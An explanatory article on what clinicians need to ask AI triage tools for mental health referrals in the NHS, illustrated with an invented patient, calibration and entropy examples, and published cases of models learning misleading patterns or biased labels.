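# Showing why an AI triage tool sent a patient to a particular clinical team

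## How referrals are triaged and what an AI tool adds

Triage is a health service's decision, made before anyone has assessed the patient, to accept a referral, reject it or send it to another team. In mental health care, the people who triage referrals rely almost entirely on the text of a referral letter, usually from a general practitioner (GP), and any notes the service already holds. Researchers are now building software that reads the same text and recommends a team. Clinicians will often want to know what in the record led to a recommendation. A tool is interrogable if they can ask it that question and check the answer against the record.

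### From the letter to the team

In England's National Health Service (NHS), a patient normally sees a GP first, and the GP refers those who need a specialist to secondary care. For mental health, that mostly means a community mental health team (CMHT), a local group of nurses, doctors, psychologists and social workers who treat the whole range of mental illness. CMHTs look after about 96% of the people who need specialist mental health care, according to *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a triage model built from the records of an Oxford NHS trust. Many areas also have separate sub-specialty teams for eating disorders, a first episode of psychosis, mental illness around childbirth, dementia and other problems of old age, and mental illness in people with an intellectual disability.

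Leah, an invented patient, is 26 and had a baby seven months ago. Her GP writes that she has barely slept for weeks, has lost weight, and is certain the neighbours are discussing her through the wall. On risk, the GP reports no self-harm and says that her mother is staying with her. Another GP might have left out the risk information or the weight loss. Flew, Elisha-Aboh and Alikhan (2022) began their audit of a CMHT, *An Evaluation of the Referral Process From General Practice*, from the premise that such letters vary greatly in content and quality, and that letters with too little information delay triage.

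In many places the letter goes to a single point of access, often run jointly by several CMHTs, where a few clinicians triage all incoming referrals. Suppose a nurse there picks up Leah's letter and opens her electronic health record (EHR). It would be empty if Leah had never been in contact with this provider, but she spent some months with its eating disorder service at 17. The dated notes from that time range from a line or two about a missed phone call to full assessments of several thousand words. The nurse also needs to know things that no patient record contains, such as which sub-specialty teams exist locally and which patients they will take.

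The CMHT can then do one of three things. It can accept Leah, and one of its staff will assess her in person. It can reject the referral because the letter has too little information to decide on or because nothing in it warrants specialist care, and Leah will stay with her GP. Or it can send her to a sub-specialty team that seems a better fit.

The nurse seldom decides this alone. Teams usually settle referrals at a multidisciplinary team (MDT) meeting, where different professions discuss new cases together. Rauf and Broadhurst (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Mental Health Referrals*, reviewed six months of referrals to one team in Derbyshire and found that 96% of them led to a triage MDT meeting. The team accepted 67%. It wrote to the referrer in 70% of cases, so in roughly three in ten the referrer got no letter about the outcome, let alone a reason. This was one newly set-up service,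 and other teams may do better or worse.

### Bouncing and hidden waits

Leah's GP could have bypassed the front door, because a referrer who suspects a particular condition can write directly to the sub-specialty team for it, where one exists. Suppose the GP, worried by what Leah said about her neighbours, had written to the early intervention team, which treats people in a first episode of psychosis (losing touch with reality, for instance through delusions or hearing voices). The team disagrees because an exhausted mother in a thin-walled flat may just be overhearing people. It forwards the letter to the CMHT, where triage begins again. The CMHT suggests the perinatal team, which treats mental illness around childbirth. The perinatal team sees the weight loss and the old notes and suggests the eating disorders team. Each team's response is defensible, but none of them has met Leah yet.

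When one team passes a referred patient on to another, clinicians call it referral bouncing. Taylor and colleagues accept that this can be a sound clinical decision. It does damage when team after team argues that the patient is someone else's responsibility, for reasons that outsiders cannot see. These patients form a hidden waiting list, because they are still waiting for a triage outcome and no team is yet responsible for them. Some get worse in the meantime and end up in emergency care in a crisis. Centre for Mental Health's *The Big Mental Health Report 2026* (2026), written with the charity Mind, describes people deteriorating while they wait for primary and secondary care. Its headline figure, a third of respondents, concerns waits for GPs and charities, so it does not measure the harm done between referral and acceptance.

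It is harder to find out what happens inside the meetings, and the best-known evidence is old. For *A qualitative study of referral to community mental health teams*, Chew-Graham, Slade and colleagues (2007) interviewed 35 GPs and 17 CMHT team leaders and psychiatrists in Croydon and Manchester. They also taped 17 of the meetings at which teams allocated new referrals, so they could compare what people said about their decisions with the decisions themselves. Nearly everyone agreed that CMHTs exist for people with severe and lasting mental illness, but this agreement did not hold when teams considered actual referrals. Teams interpreted their criteria flexibly, taking account of their own capacity and roles, and the meetings spent little time on what the referred patient needed. One leader said the team ran almost a psychosis service, while another thought their team had a lower threshold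 than its neighbours. A third, asked how the team reached its decisions, began by calling the question "a difficult one".

Two of the findings matter for training software on such decisions. First, psychiatrists considered who had sent the referral. One described giving a doubtful referral the benefit of the doubt because the GP rarely referred patients and was usually astute. The same psychiatrist suspected that the opposite happened, less consciously, with GPs the team considered poor referrers. The decision therefore partly reflects a GP's reputation, which is not in the patient's notes. Second, team leaders believed some GPs exaggerated risk to get a patient seen (one GP insisted on never doing so), which makes the letter partly an attempt to persuade.

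The study is limited because 14 of its 17 tapes came from Croydon, only five of 14 psychiatrists agreed to an interview, and the work is nearly two decades old. Taylor and colleagues made the same criticisms of triage in 2024, but they drew on earlier literature, so their paper repeats the criticisms more than it confirms them. Still, nothing in the Derbyshire audit, which counted letters and outcomes, suggests that giving reasons has become routine.

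The volume of referrals makes these problems worse. Taylor and colleagues report between 370,000 and 470,000 new referrals to secondary mental health services in England in each month of 2023. In July 2026 services received 529,226, about 17,000 a day, according to NHS Digital's *Mental Health Services Monthly Statistics, Performance July 2026* (2026). That count includes children's services and learning disability and autism services, but excludes people in contact only with Talking Therapies, the NHS's separate service for common problems such as anxiety. One patient can account for several referrals.

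July may have been an unusually busy month. The NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) gives 462,105 for April 2026, which is within the 2023 range but 7% above April 2025. Monthly figures also change after publication. In NHS Digital's *Performance September 2025*, the final count of people in contact with services that month was 2.18 million, up from an initial 2.15 million. Demand is rising, but by less than a comparison of July 2026 with 2023 would suggest.

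### From a record to a probability for each team

Software can read a long record quickly, though it can do little about a team that has no room for new patients. Taylor and colleagues hope that a tool could find the relevant passages in the record, show them to the triage clinician, and help the clinician justify why a given team does or does not suit the patient.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. In the process it learns a lot about how people use words, which researchers can then apply to other tasks. The training text has to be suitable, but in 2024 Taylor and colleagues knew of no public model trained on the language of NHS mental health notes, and most of the clinical models available had learned from American records. Length is also a problem, because some widely used models can process only 512 tokens at a time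 (a token is a word or a piece of one), and just one of Leah's old assessments would be several times that length.

The model turns a piece of text into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Hears the neighbours discussing her" and "reports voices commenting through the wall" share hardly any words, yet their embeddings should lie close together. This is useful, but embeddings also make the tool's decisions hard to explain. No single number stands for psychosis or weight loss, so a clinician who looked at Leah's embedding would learn nothing from it.

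A classifier takes the embedding and scores each team. In the simplest version it multiplies every number in the list by a weight that belongs to that team and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are the numbers in the embedding, the w's are the team's weights, and b is a constant. Suppose Leah's scores are 2 for early intervention, 1 for perinatal and 0 for eating disorders. The classifier turns these into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each result by their total of 11.11. Early intervention gets 0.67, perinatal 0.24 and eating disorders 0.09. The tool recommends the first and may show all three.

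The weights come from past cases. Each training case pairs a record with a label, which is the outcome the model has to predict. Here, the label is the team that accepted the patient. The model predicts a label, compares it with the correct one, and adjusts its weights slightly so that the correct label would have scored higher. It repeats this over thousands of cases.

It is easy to read too much into the 0.67. It is not a 67% chance that Leah has psychosis. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen, then about two-thirds of past patients who got that score went to the early intervention team. Whether they should have gone there is another matter. If a team used to take patients from GPs it trusted and turn away similar ones from GPs it did not, the labels carry that habit, and the model has learned from them without ever seeing the cause.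 The three probabilities also have to add up to one. A classifier of this kind that knows only three teams will divide Leah among those three even if none of them is right for her, and it cannot recommend rejection unless rejection was one of its labels. (Some models give each team a separate yes-or-no probability instead, which lets several teams score high, or none.)

### Advising, sorting and routing

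The same three probabilities can do very different jobs, depending on where in the pathway a service puts them.

A tool can advise the nurse, who sees its recommendation alongside Leah's letter and record and either takes it to the MDT meeting or ignores it. If the tool is wrong, someone with the evidence in front of them has a chance to notice.

A tool can also sort referrals before a clinician reads them. It might put urgent referrals at the top of the queue, or put Leah's in a pile marked "psychosis". A clinician still reads every letter, but the software determines the order and the heading each one appears under. A patient wrongly placed at the bottom therefore waits longer, even though no one decided that she should.

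The tool can also route referrals without review. Leah's letter then goes straight to the early intervention team, and no triage clinician reads it. The first person who could spot a mistake is whoever receives her. If the tool has instead sent her away with self-care advice, there may be nobody to spot it.

The Oxford model, still a research system, belongs to the first group. Taylor and colleagues stress that they do not propose to automate triage. The tools that patients are meeting in 2026 are used before a GP has written any letter, and they choose between kinds of service rather than between mental health teams. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that more than 200 GP practices and groups of practices, covering about three million patients, use Rapid Health's Smart Triage. Patients can book appointments through it, so it at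 least sorts people before a clinician looks. Where no member of staff checks the request behind a booking, it also routes patients without review.

The largest plan is for the NHS App, the health service's own phone app. In July 2026 NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* announced an AI triage tool that is to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and every user of the app by April 2028. The tool, called My NHS GP, asks questions that change with the patient's answers. It then either passes the information to clinicians, who use it to decide whom to see first, or directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice. The first use falls somewhere between advising and sorting. The second, on that description, is routing without review. NHS Digital's *The NHS App from digital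 front door to lifelong companion* says the app's AI-assisted triage "will include clinical review", so the second use would be reviewed routing if a clinician checks each direction before the patient acts on it. If the check comes afterwards, or skips patients sent to a pharmacy or told to manage at home, the software would still be making the decision for those patients.

The evidence behind the rollout does not show whether the tool triages patients well. NHS England reports that at the pilot practice in Sussex, which serves 23,000 patients, 29% fewer people queued on the phone, while patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they had moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. A shorter phone queue is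 welcome, but it would be just as short if the tool had sent people to the wrong place.

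## What a clinician must be able to ask of a recommendation

The nurse triaging Leah's referral sees a score of 0.67 for early intervention, but suspects that the perinatal team would suit her better. If the tool is interrogable, the nurse can settle the matter by questioning it and checking its answers. The tool falls short if she can't question it, or if nobody can check the answers it gives. For example, nobody could check the answer "The overall clinical picture suggests psychosis", because nothing in Leah's record could prove it wrong.

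Taylor and colleagues set four requirements for their Oxford system. It had to read raw notes of any length, run on modest hardware, learn without experts labelling the text by hand, and let users interrogate the model. By the last they meant that users should see the evidence in the record that drives a recommendation, and they cited official guidance on people's right to an explanation. Clinicians also have other questions, such as what the tool failed to read.

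### Interrogable is not the same as explainable

In 2023 members of the same Oxford group reviewed 25 papers on explainable AI in mental health and found no agreed meaning for "explainable". Many researchers treated the technique they had used as the definition. Elsewhere in AI research, the word usually means that a second, simpler model accounts for the outputs of a complex one. The group dropped the term in its own framework, TIFU (Transparency and Interpretability For Understandability), which defines a model as understandable if it is both transparent and interpretable.

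The framework splits a model into two stages:

y = g(f(x))

Here x is the record, f turns the record into features, and g turns the features into an output, y. In a triage tool, f is the language model that produces the embedding and g is the classifier that scores the teams.

Transparency concerns the input, x, and its features, f(x). A model is transparent if its features match the way clinicians already understand the input, or if the relationships between those features have a clinical meaning. Age and a memory-test score easily meet this standard. The 768 numbers in the Oxford model's embedding do not meet it individually, but the embedding as a whole could if patients with similar problems have similar embeddings.

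Interpretability concerns g, the step from features to output. It can be achieved in three ways: someone can state the calculation, the model's weights can have a clinical meaning, or users can explore how the output changes when the input does. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, allows all three. A classifier on top of an embedding uses simple arithmetic, but its weights have no clinical meaning. The group expected interpretability in complex models to come mostly from letting users explore. Where developers cannot avoid an opaque stage, TIFU's advice is to confine it to f, the step that produces the features, and keep g simple, though the group conceded that a simple g may not always be good enough.

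Interrogability is a narrower and more practical matter, because it concerns one user's questions about one patient. A supplier could publish every weight in its model and still leave the nurse unable to find out why Leah's score for early intervention is so high. Another could attach a coloured chart to each recommendation, which many researchers would call explainable, and offer no way to ask about the perinatal team. An opaque model, on the other hand, can be interrogable if users can probe it and check what they get. (Checking against the record has a limit. A passage can be in the letter, and sound persuasive, without having affected the score at all. An explanation is faithful only if it names what did affect the score, and that takes separate tests.)

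The TIFU group argued that psychiatry has a heightened need for understandable models, because its symptoms, causes and diagnoses are linked only by probability. Suppose that 80% of people with psychosis hold abnormal beliefs. It is tempting to conclude that a patient with an abnormal belief probably has psychosis. But imagine 1,000 referrals, of which 50 are for people with psychosis and 500 for people with depression, and suppose 8% of the people with depression hold such beliefs. That makes 40 people in each group, so the belief alone does not favour either diagnosis. In symbols, for a diagnosis D and a symptom S:

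Pr(D | S) ∝ Pr(S | D) × Pr(D)

Clinicians reason from symptoms back to the diagnosis that best explains them, and the group wanted software to present its output in a form that suits this reasoning. A display that only linked Leah's belief about her neighbours to psychosis would leave out the competing diagnosis and how common each one is.

The comparison with other fields is weaker than the rest of the argument, because chest pain also has many possible causes. The more important difference may be that a scan or blood test can often establish the cause of chest pain later, whereas few such tests exist for psychiatric diagnoses. This makes a wrong recommendation harder to discover afterwards, so checking the reasons for it matters more.

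### Six questions about Leah

If an explanation is an answer to a question, designers can start by collecting the questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) listed the questions that existing techniques could answer, including why, why not, what if, and what would have to change to get a different result. They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what users asked. Of the 170 questions collected, 124 fitted the list. One designer of a clinical tool said doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The study relied on designers' accounts of users, all from one company, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the list to study users' needs directly.

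*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare. The interviewers asked what questions the tool would have to answer, and then what a good answer would look like. The table lists questions the tool would have to answer for Leah's nurse, with invented examples of good answers.

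| Question | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages counted? | "Certain the neighbours are discussing her through the wall" (GP's letter, with its date) | "Key factors: mental state, social context" |
| Why early intervention and not perinatal? | The belief about the neighbours favours early intervention. The recent birth favours perinatal, but by less. | "Early intervention had the highest score" |
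| How sure is the tool? | 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with the share of past patients at each score who went to that team | "High confidence" |
| What was missing or unread? | The letter does not mention any earlier psychosis. The tool did not read the notes from before a stated date. | "Record processed successfully" |
| What change would alter the answer? | Without the sentence about the neighbours, perinatal comes first. | "Further information may affect this result" |
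| Which past patients resemble her? | Short anonymous summaries of the closest cases, including some that went to other teams | "Similar to 312 early intervention patients" |

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) matches these kinds of questions to techniques that can answer them. A buyer can test the answers without understanding the techniques. A few hundred of the service's own closed referrals are enough for the test, provided the supplier has never seen them.

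A clinician must be able to ask which passages counted towards the recommendation. The easiest check is whether each quotation appears word for word in the record, under the right date. The buyer can then delete the highlighted passages and run the referral again. The team's score should fall further than it does after deleting other text of the same length. The tool should also highlight only a few passages, because a letter with half its words highlighted gives the nurse little help. Zhou and Geng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety*, wrote that clinicians doing triage need "a small number of reliable reasons", and warned against "decorative feature-importance plots".

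**Why this team and not the next.** This is a contrastive question, and it can have a different answer from a plain "why". Suppose for simplicity that each passage in Leah's letter adds a fixed amount to each team's score:

| Passage | Early intervention | Perinatal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain the neighbours are discussing her | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Has barely slept for weeks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
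| Had a baby seven months ago | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Sleeplessness added 0.6 to the scores of both the early intervention and perinatal teams, so it is a correct answer to "Why early intervention?" but not to "Why early intervention and not perinatal?" The difference column also shows what counts against the recommendation. A buyer can test whether the tool really compares teams by picking referrals where two teams, A and B, scored closely, then asking why A was better than B and why B was better than A. If the tool gives the same passages both times, it is only answering "Why A?" and "Why B?"

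A clinician must be able to ask what change would alter the recommendation. Without the sentence about the neighbours, the score for early intervention falls to 0.4 and the score for perinatal rises to 1.4. If eating disorders stays at 0, the probabilities become 0.23 for early intervention, 0.62 for perinatal and 0.15 for eating disorders, so perinatal comes first. (A real language model does not simply add up the effects of separate passages, because each passage affects how it processes the others, so the tool has to run the whole letter again without the sentence.) The nurse then knows that the recommendation depends on one sentence, and she can ring the GP to find out exactly what Leah said. An answer such as "if the patient were 70" may be true, but she cannot act on it.

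Liao and colleagues also list the reverse question of how much could change without altering the result. A buyer can test this by swapping the GP's name, reordering the paragraphs or correcting the spelling, none of which should move Leah to another team.

**What was missing or unread.** A fact may be missing from the record, or the tool may not have read the part that contains it. The records that Taylor and colleagues used ran from about 300 tokens to 50,000, and their best method could process about 12,000 on their hardware. One record in ten was longer than about 11,400 tokens, so slightly fewer than one in ten would exceed the limit. They fed in the newest notes first, so the oldest would be left out. If a patient had a much longer history than Leah's, the tool could miss notes about an eating disorder at 17. To test for this, the buyer can add a decisive sentence to the oldest note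 in a very long record. If the scores do not change at all, the tool has probably not read the sentence, and the display should have given a warning.

Gaps in the letter need a different test. A GP who writes nothing about self-harm has not reported that there is none. If the buyer deletes the sentence about risk from Leah's letter, the display should list risk information as missing, even if the scores don't change.

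**Which past patients resemble this one?** The nurse has no good reason to open other patients' notes, so she depends on the summaries of their cases. Several clinicians could read a sample of these summaries without knowing which cases the tool had picked and which came at random from the same team. If they cannot tell the tool's picks from the random cases, the resemblance means little.

### What "Team Y" leaves out

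One designer whom Liao and colleagues interviewed called 67% confidence "a stupid and hard to use metric", because people do not talk to one another that way. Hiding the number can be worse. The 2021 protocol for CHRONOSIG, a project to build a triage tool for English mental health trusts, gives an example in which Team W scores 0.1, Team X 0.3, Team Y 0.5 and Team Z 0.1. The simplest rule is to recommend the team with the highest score, so the screen shows only Team Y.

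CHRONOSIG's designers proposed adding a measure of confidence based on entropy, which is a way of expressing how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For each team, the formula multiplies the probability by its logarithm to base 2. It then adds up the results and reverses the sign. For the four teams:

H = 0.332 + 0.521 + 0.500 + 0.332 ≈ 1.69 bits

The entropy would be 0 if one team had a probability of 1, and 2 bits, the maximum for four teams, if each had 0.25. At 1.69 bits, the tool's probabilities are much closer to an even split than to certainty, which a clinician could not tell from "Team Y" alone.

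If the scores are well calibrated, about 50 of every 100 past patients with scores like these went to Team Y and about 30 went to Team X. Someone who always followed the recommendation would disagree with the historical decision about half the time, and in most of those cases Team X had accepted the patient. A nurse who sees only "Team Y" has no reason to look for evidence for Team X.

The nurse needs all four scores, however, because entropy cannot replace them. If Y and X each scored 0.5 and the other teams scored 0, the entropy would fall to 1 bit, and the tool would look more confident even though its top two teams were tied. Entropy also doesn't identify the runner-up.

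She may also need to ask what the 0.3 means. CHRONOSIG's designers pointed out that Team X might benefit the patient as well, for instance because the patient has a second condition that X often treats. So 0.3 could mean that the model cannot tell which of two teams is right, or that the patient has needs that both could meet. Asking which passages support X may show which it is. (If a tool scores each team separately and the scores do not add up to 1, this entropy formula no longer applies.)

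A buyer can check the scores by grouping its closed referrals by score and counting how many patients in each group went to the team in question. Zhou and Geng include this comparison of predicted with observed results in the minimum evidence they would want for such a tool. Small teams will need more cases, because any score can look accurate on a handful of referrals.

### A diagnosis does not choose a team

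Suppose the nurse agrees that Leah probably has psychosis. She still cannot route the referral, because either the early intervention team or the perinatal team could be responsible for psychosis that begins after childbirth. She needs to know which conditions, ages, places and degrees of urgency each team covers (its remit). If the tool gave only "psychotic symptoms" as its reason, that would fit both teams. "Psychotic symptoms, and the perinatal team accepts women until a year after the birth" would tell her that Leah, seven months after giving birth, is still eligible for the perinatal team (the one-year rule is invented, and local rules will differ).

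The Oxford data show how much the right referral can depend on a team's remit. For referrals first received by the early intervention team, Taylor and colleagues put the probability of an onward referral within 30 days at 0.47 to a general CMHT and 0.43 to a crisis team. They suggested that many of the patients who went to a CMHT may not have met the criteria for a first episode of psychosis. Crisis teams see patients within hours, whatever the diagnosis, and people in crisis often have symptoms that resemble psychosis. A tool that gave "signs of psychosis" as its reason could therefore be right about the symptoms and still send an urgent case to the wrong team.

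Past care can mislead in a similar way. Taylor and colleagues wrote an invented note about a patient who had been treated by a learning disability team but now needed an assessment for falls and adaptations at home. The old diagnosis suggests the previous team, whereas the current needs suggest the team for older adults. A useful reason would show which of the two the tool had relied on.

A model can't easily give reasons of this kind, because the records it learns from show which team accepted a patient but seldom show why. It may learn that older patients tend to go to one team without learning that the team has an age limit. If the screen shows a team's remit next to the recommendation, someone has probably added it from a separate list. That is helpful, but the display should make clear that the remit is a justification and did not produce the score. Otherwise the nurse may assume that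 the tool has checked the date of birth of Leah's baby.

A buyer can change that date to make the baby three years old. The display should then warn that Leah is outside the perinatal team's remit, even if the model still gives the team a high score. Someone also has to keep the list up to date. Written criteria may not be enough, because the teams that Chew-Graham and colleagues recorded applied theirs so flexibly.

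### How radiologists questioned tools that gave no reasons

A nurse may never ask for the answers in the table, even when all of them are available. The closest look at how clinicians question AI at work comes from radiology. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, with more than 500 hours of observation over ten months. The radiologists worked in three departments: one diagnosed lung cancer, one diagnosed breast cancer, and one assessed whether children's bones were maturing normally. In each, they made their own judgement first and then opened an AI tool's result. The tools gave no reasons and disagreed with the radiologists in most of the cases the researchers saw.

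Only the lung radiologists regularly took the tool's results into account. When the tool circled a spot they had not noticed, they could get no more information from it, so they examined the scan more closely. They zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist had missed three spots that the tool marked as possible nodules (small growths that may be cancerous). After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

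The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. In the children's department, the only evidence was one hand x-ray, which radiologists compared with a textbook of standard images spaced one year of age apart. The tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, and nobody could tell where the extra precision came from. Looking at the same x-ray again rarely changed anyone's mind.

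Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things affect whether professionals question a tool: whether it reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other material they can examine. The study covered three departments, too few to separate these influences. The researchers also lacked long-term results for patients, so they could not tell whether the lung radiologists' extra work made their diagnoses more accurate. The study does show that people will question an opaque tool if it points to a place they have the means to inspect. The researchers still wanted better explanations, but expected them to make questioning easier without guaranteeing it.

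In a smaller example, from a Norwegian hospital, the developers changed the tool to suit clinicians' questions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) follows a team building software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would want, and got no useful reply. They then showed them predictions for real infants without any explanation. The tool gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see what the model had seen.

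The developers responded with a graph of the risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts that scored high. Highlighted passages in a referral letter would serve roughly the same purpose. When the tool later put another infant's risk at 76% and the clinicians thought it was low, the same clinician wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and carried out a further assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. The trial involved three clinicians and nine infants, and did not measure accuracy or outcomes.

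A nurse can search years of triage notes for anything that supports or contradicts a recommendation, which makes the notes more like a lung scan than a single x-ray. It is less certain that staff will have time to search them. A buyer could watch a few triage sessions with real referrals and record how often staff question the tool and how long each check takes. It should do this again some months later, because staff who question every recommendation in the first week may have stopped by the time the tool makes a serious mistake. In interviews about clinical decision support, Rahman et al. (2026) found that explanations matter most while clinicians are deciding whether to trust a tool, and less once they are used to it.

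## Whether an accurate tool needs to show its reasons

Questioning a recommendation takes time that triage staff may not have. If a tool nearly always picked the right team, a service might prefer to skip the questions and rely on the tool's track record. The usual objection is that a good track record can hide a dangerous fault. Spelled out, the safety argument makes four claims:

1. A model can score well for a bad reason.
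2. The bad reason will fail for some patients.
3. Accuracy figures can miss those failures.
4. People who inspect the model's reasons can find the fault before it hurts anyone.

Two American cases are the best-known evidence. Both support the first three claims but support the last one less well, because nobody in either case found the fault by reading an explanation of one patient's score.

### Asthma and pneumonia

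In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose thousands of weights nobody can read as medical statements. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.)

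The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home, where their risk is much higher.

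Accuracy figures could not have revealed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care and tended to survive, so the rule made predictions more accurate. The rule would have failed only once doctors acted on it, so testing the model at another hospital with the same admission habits would have confirmed it again.

The researchers found the asthma rule in a different model and inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same patients, though nobody had seen it inside a network. They knew several ways to repair this, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and so also looked safe to send home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too,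 but as a single weight that anyone could change.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. It draws a separate curve for each of 46 features, such as age, plus a few for pairs of features, and adds up the results:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

The asthma pattern reappeared, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason. The model also rated patients as safer if nobody had ordered a particular blood test, presumably because doctors did not order it for people who looked well. A triage model could likewise learn a misleading pattern from what a GP leaves out of a letter.

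A doctor might have found the asthma rule in an explanation of a single patient's score, but only if the patient had asthma and the explanation included factors that lowered the score. In their hospital readmission example, Caruana and colleagues showed the six factors that raised each patient's risk most. A display like that would have left out asthma, because it lowered the score.

Whether a reason is bad also depends on how the model is used. Caruana noted in the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, and asthmatic patients do survive more often under that care. Someone who inspects a model therefore has to know how the service will use its output.

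### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The second case is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of them at a large teaching hospital that automatically put forward everyone in the top 3% of scores for this help.

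The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above this threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

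The software did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, which its makers treated as a measure of need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to care and mistrust of it, among other reasons. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. The software did predict cost well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so it would have passed a validation study that compared predicted with actual costs.

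If the tool had explained every score, a doctor would have seen diagnoses, medicines and past costs, which are all sensible reasons to expect that someone will need help. Each curve in a fully readable model would have looked just as sensible. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores, separately for each group, with a measure the model had not been trained to predict. The manufacturer then ran the same check on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

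Involving doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

Reading a model exposed the asthma rule, but a service that relied on this method alone would have missed the fault in the cost label, which outcome data exposed. Checking only outcome data would have missed the asthma rule, because the data would have confirmed it.

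### Advice that changes with the wording

More recent audits test language models by changing a detail that should not matter and asking again. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) did this with patients' messages. Zewe reported for MIT, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, that typos, extra white space, missing gender markers and dramatic or uncertain language could all change a model's treatment advice.

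A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with doctors. It used a language model to rewrite clinical cases, changing or removing the patient's gender, or making the tone more colourful or more anxious. Ten doctors and five models then decided whether the patient should manage at home, be seen in person, or have a test or referral. Judged against the doctors' majority view, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original cases, and individual doctors were right 90.5% of the time. When the tone became colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and that of another model, Qwen2.5, fell by 16.

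Because rewriting a case can accidentally change its medical content, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority decision had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and the two least stable models lost 13 and 14. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed, but choosing cases on which they had been consistent made that likely. All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about current products. A more lasting finding is that accuracy on the original cases did not predict stability, and the model with the lowest accuracy was among the steadiest.

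The most worrying result for mental health services comes from an audit by Omar and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different social or demographic description of the patient. The models recommended a mental health assessment for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

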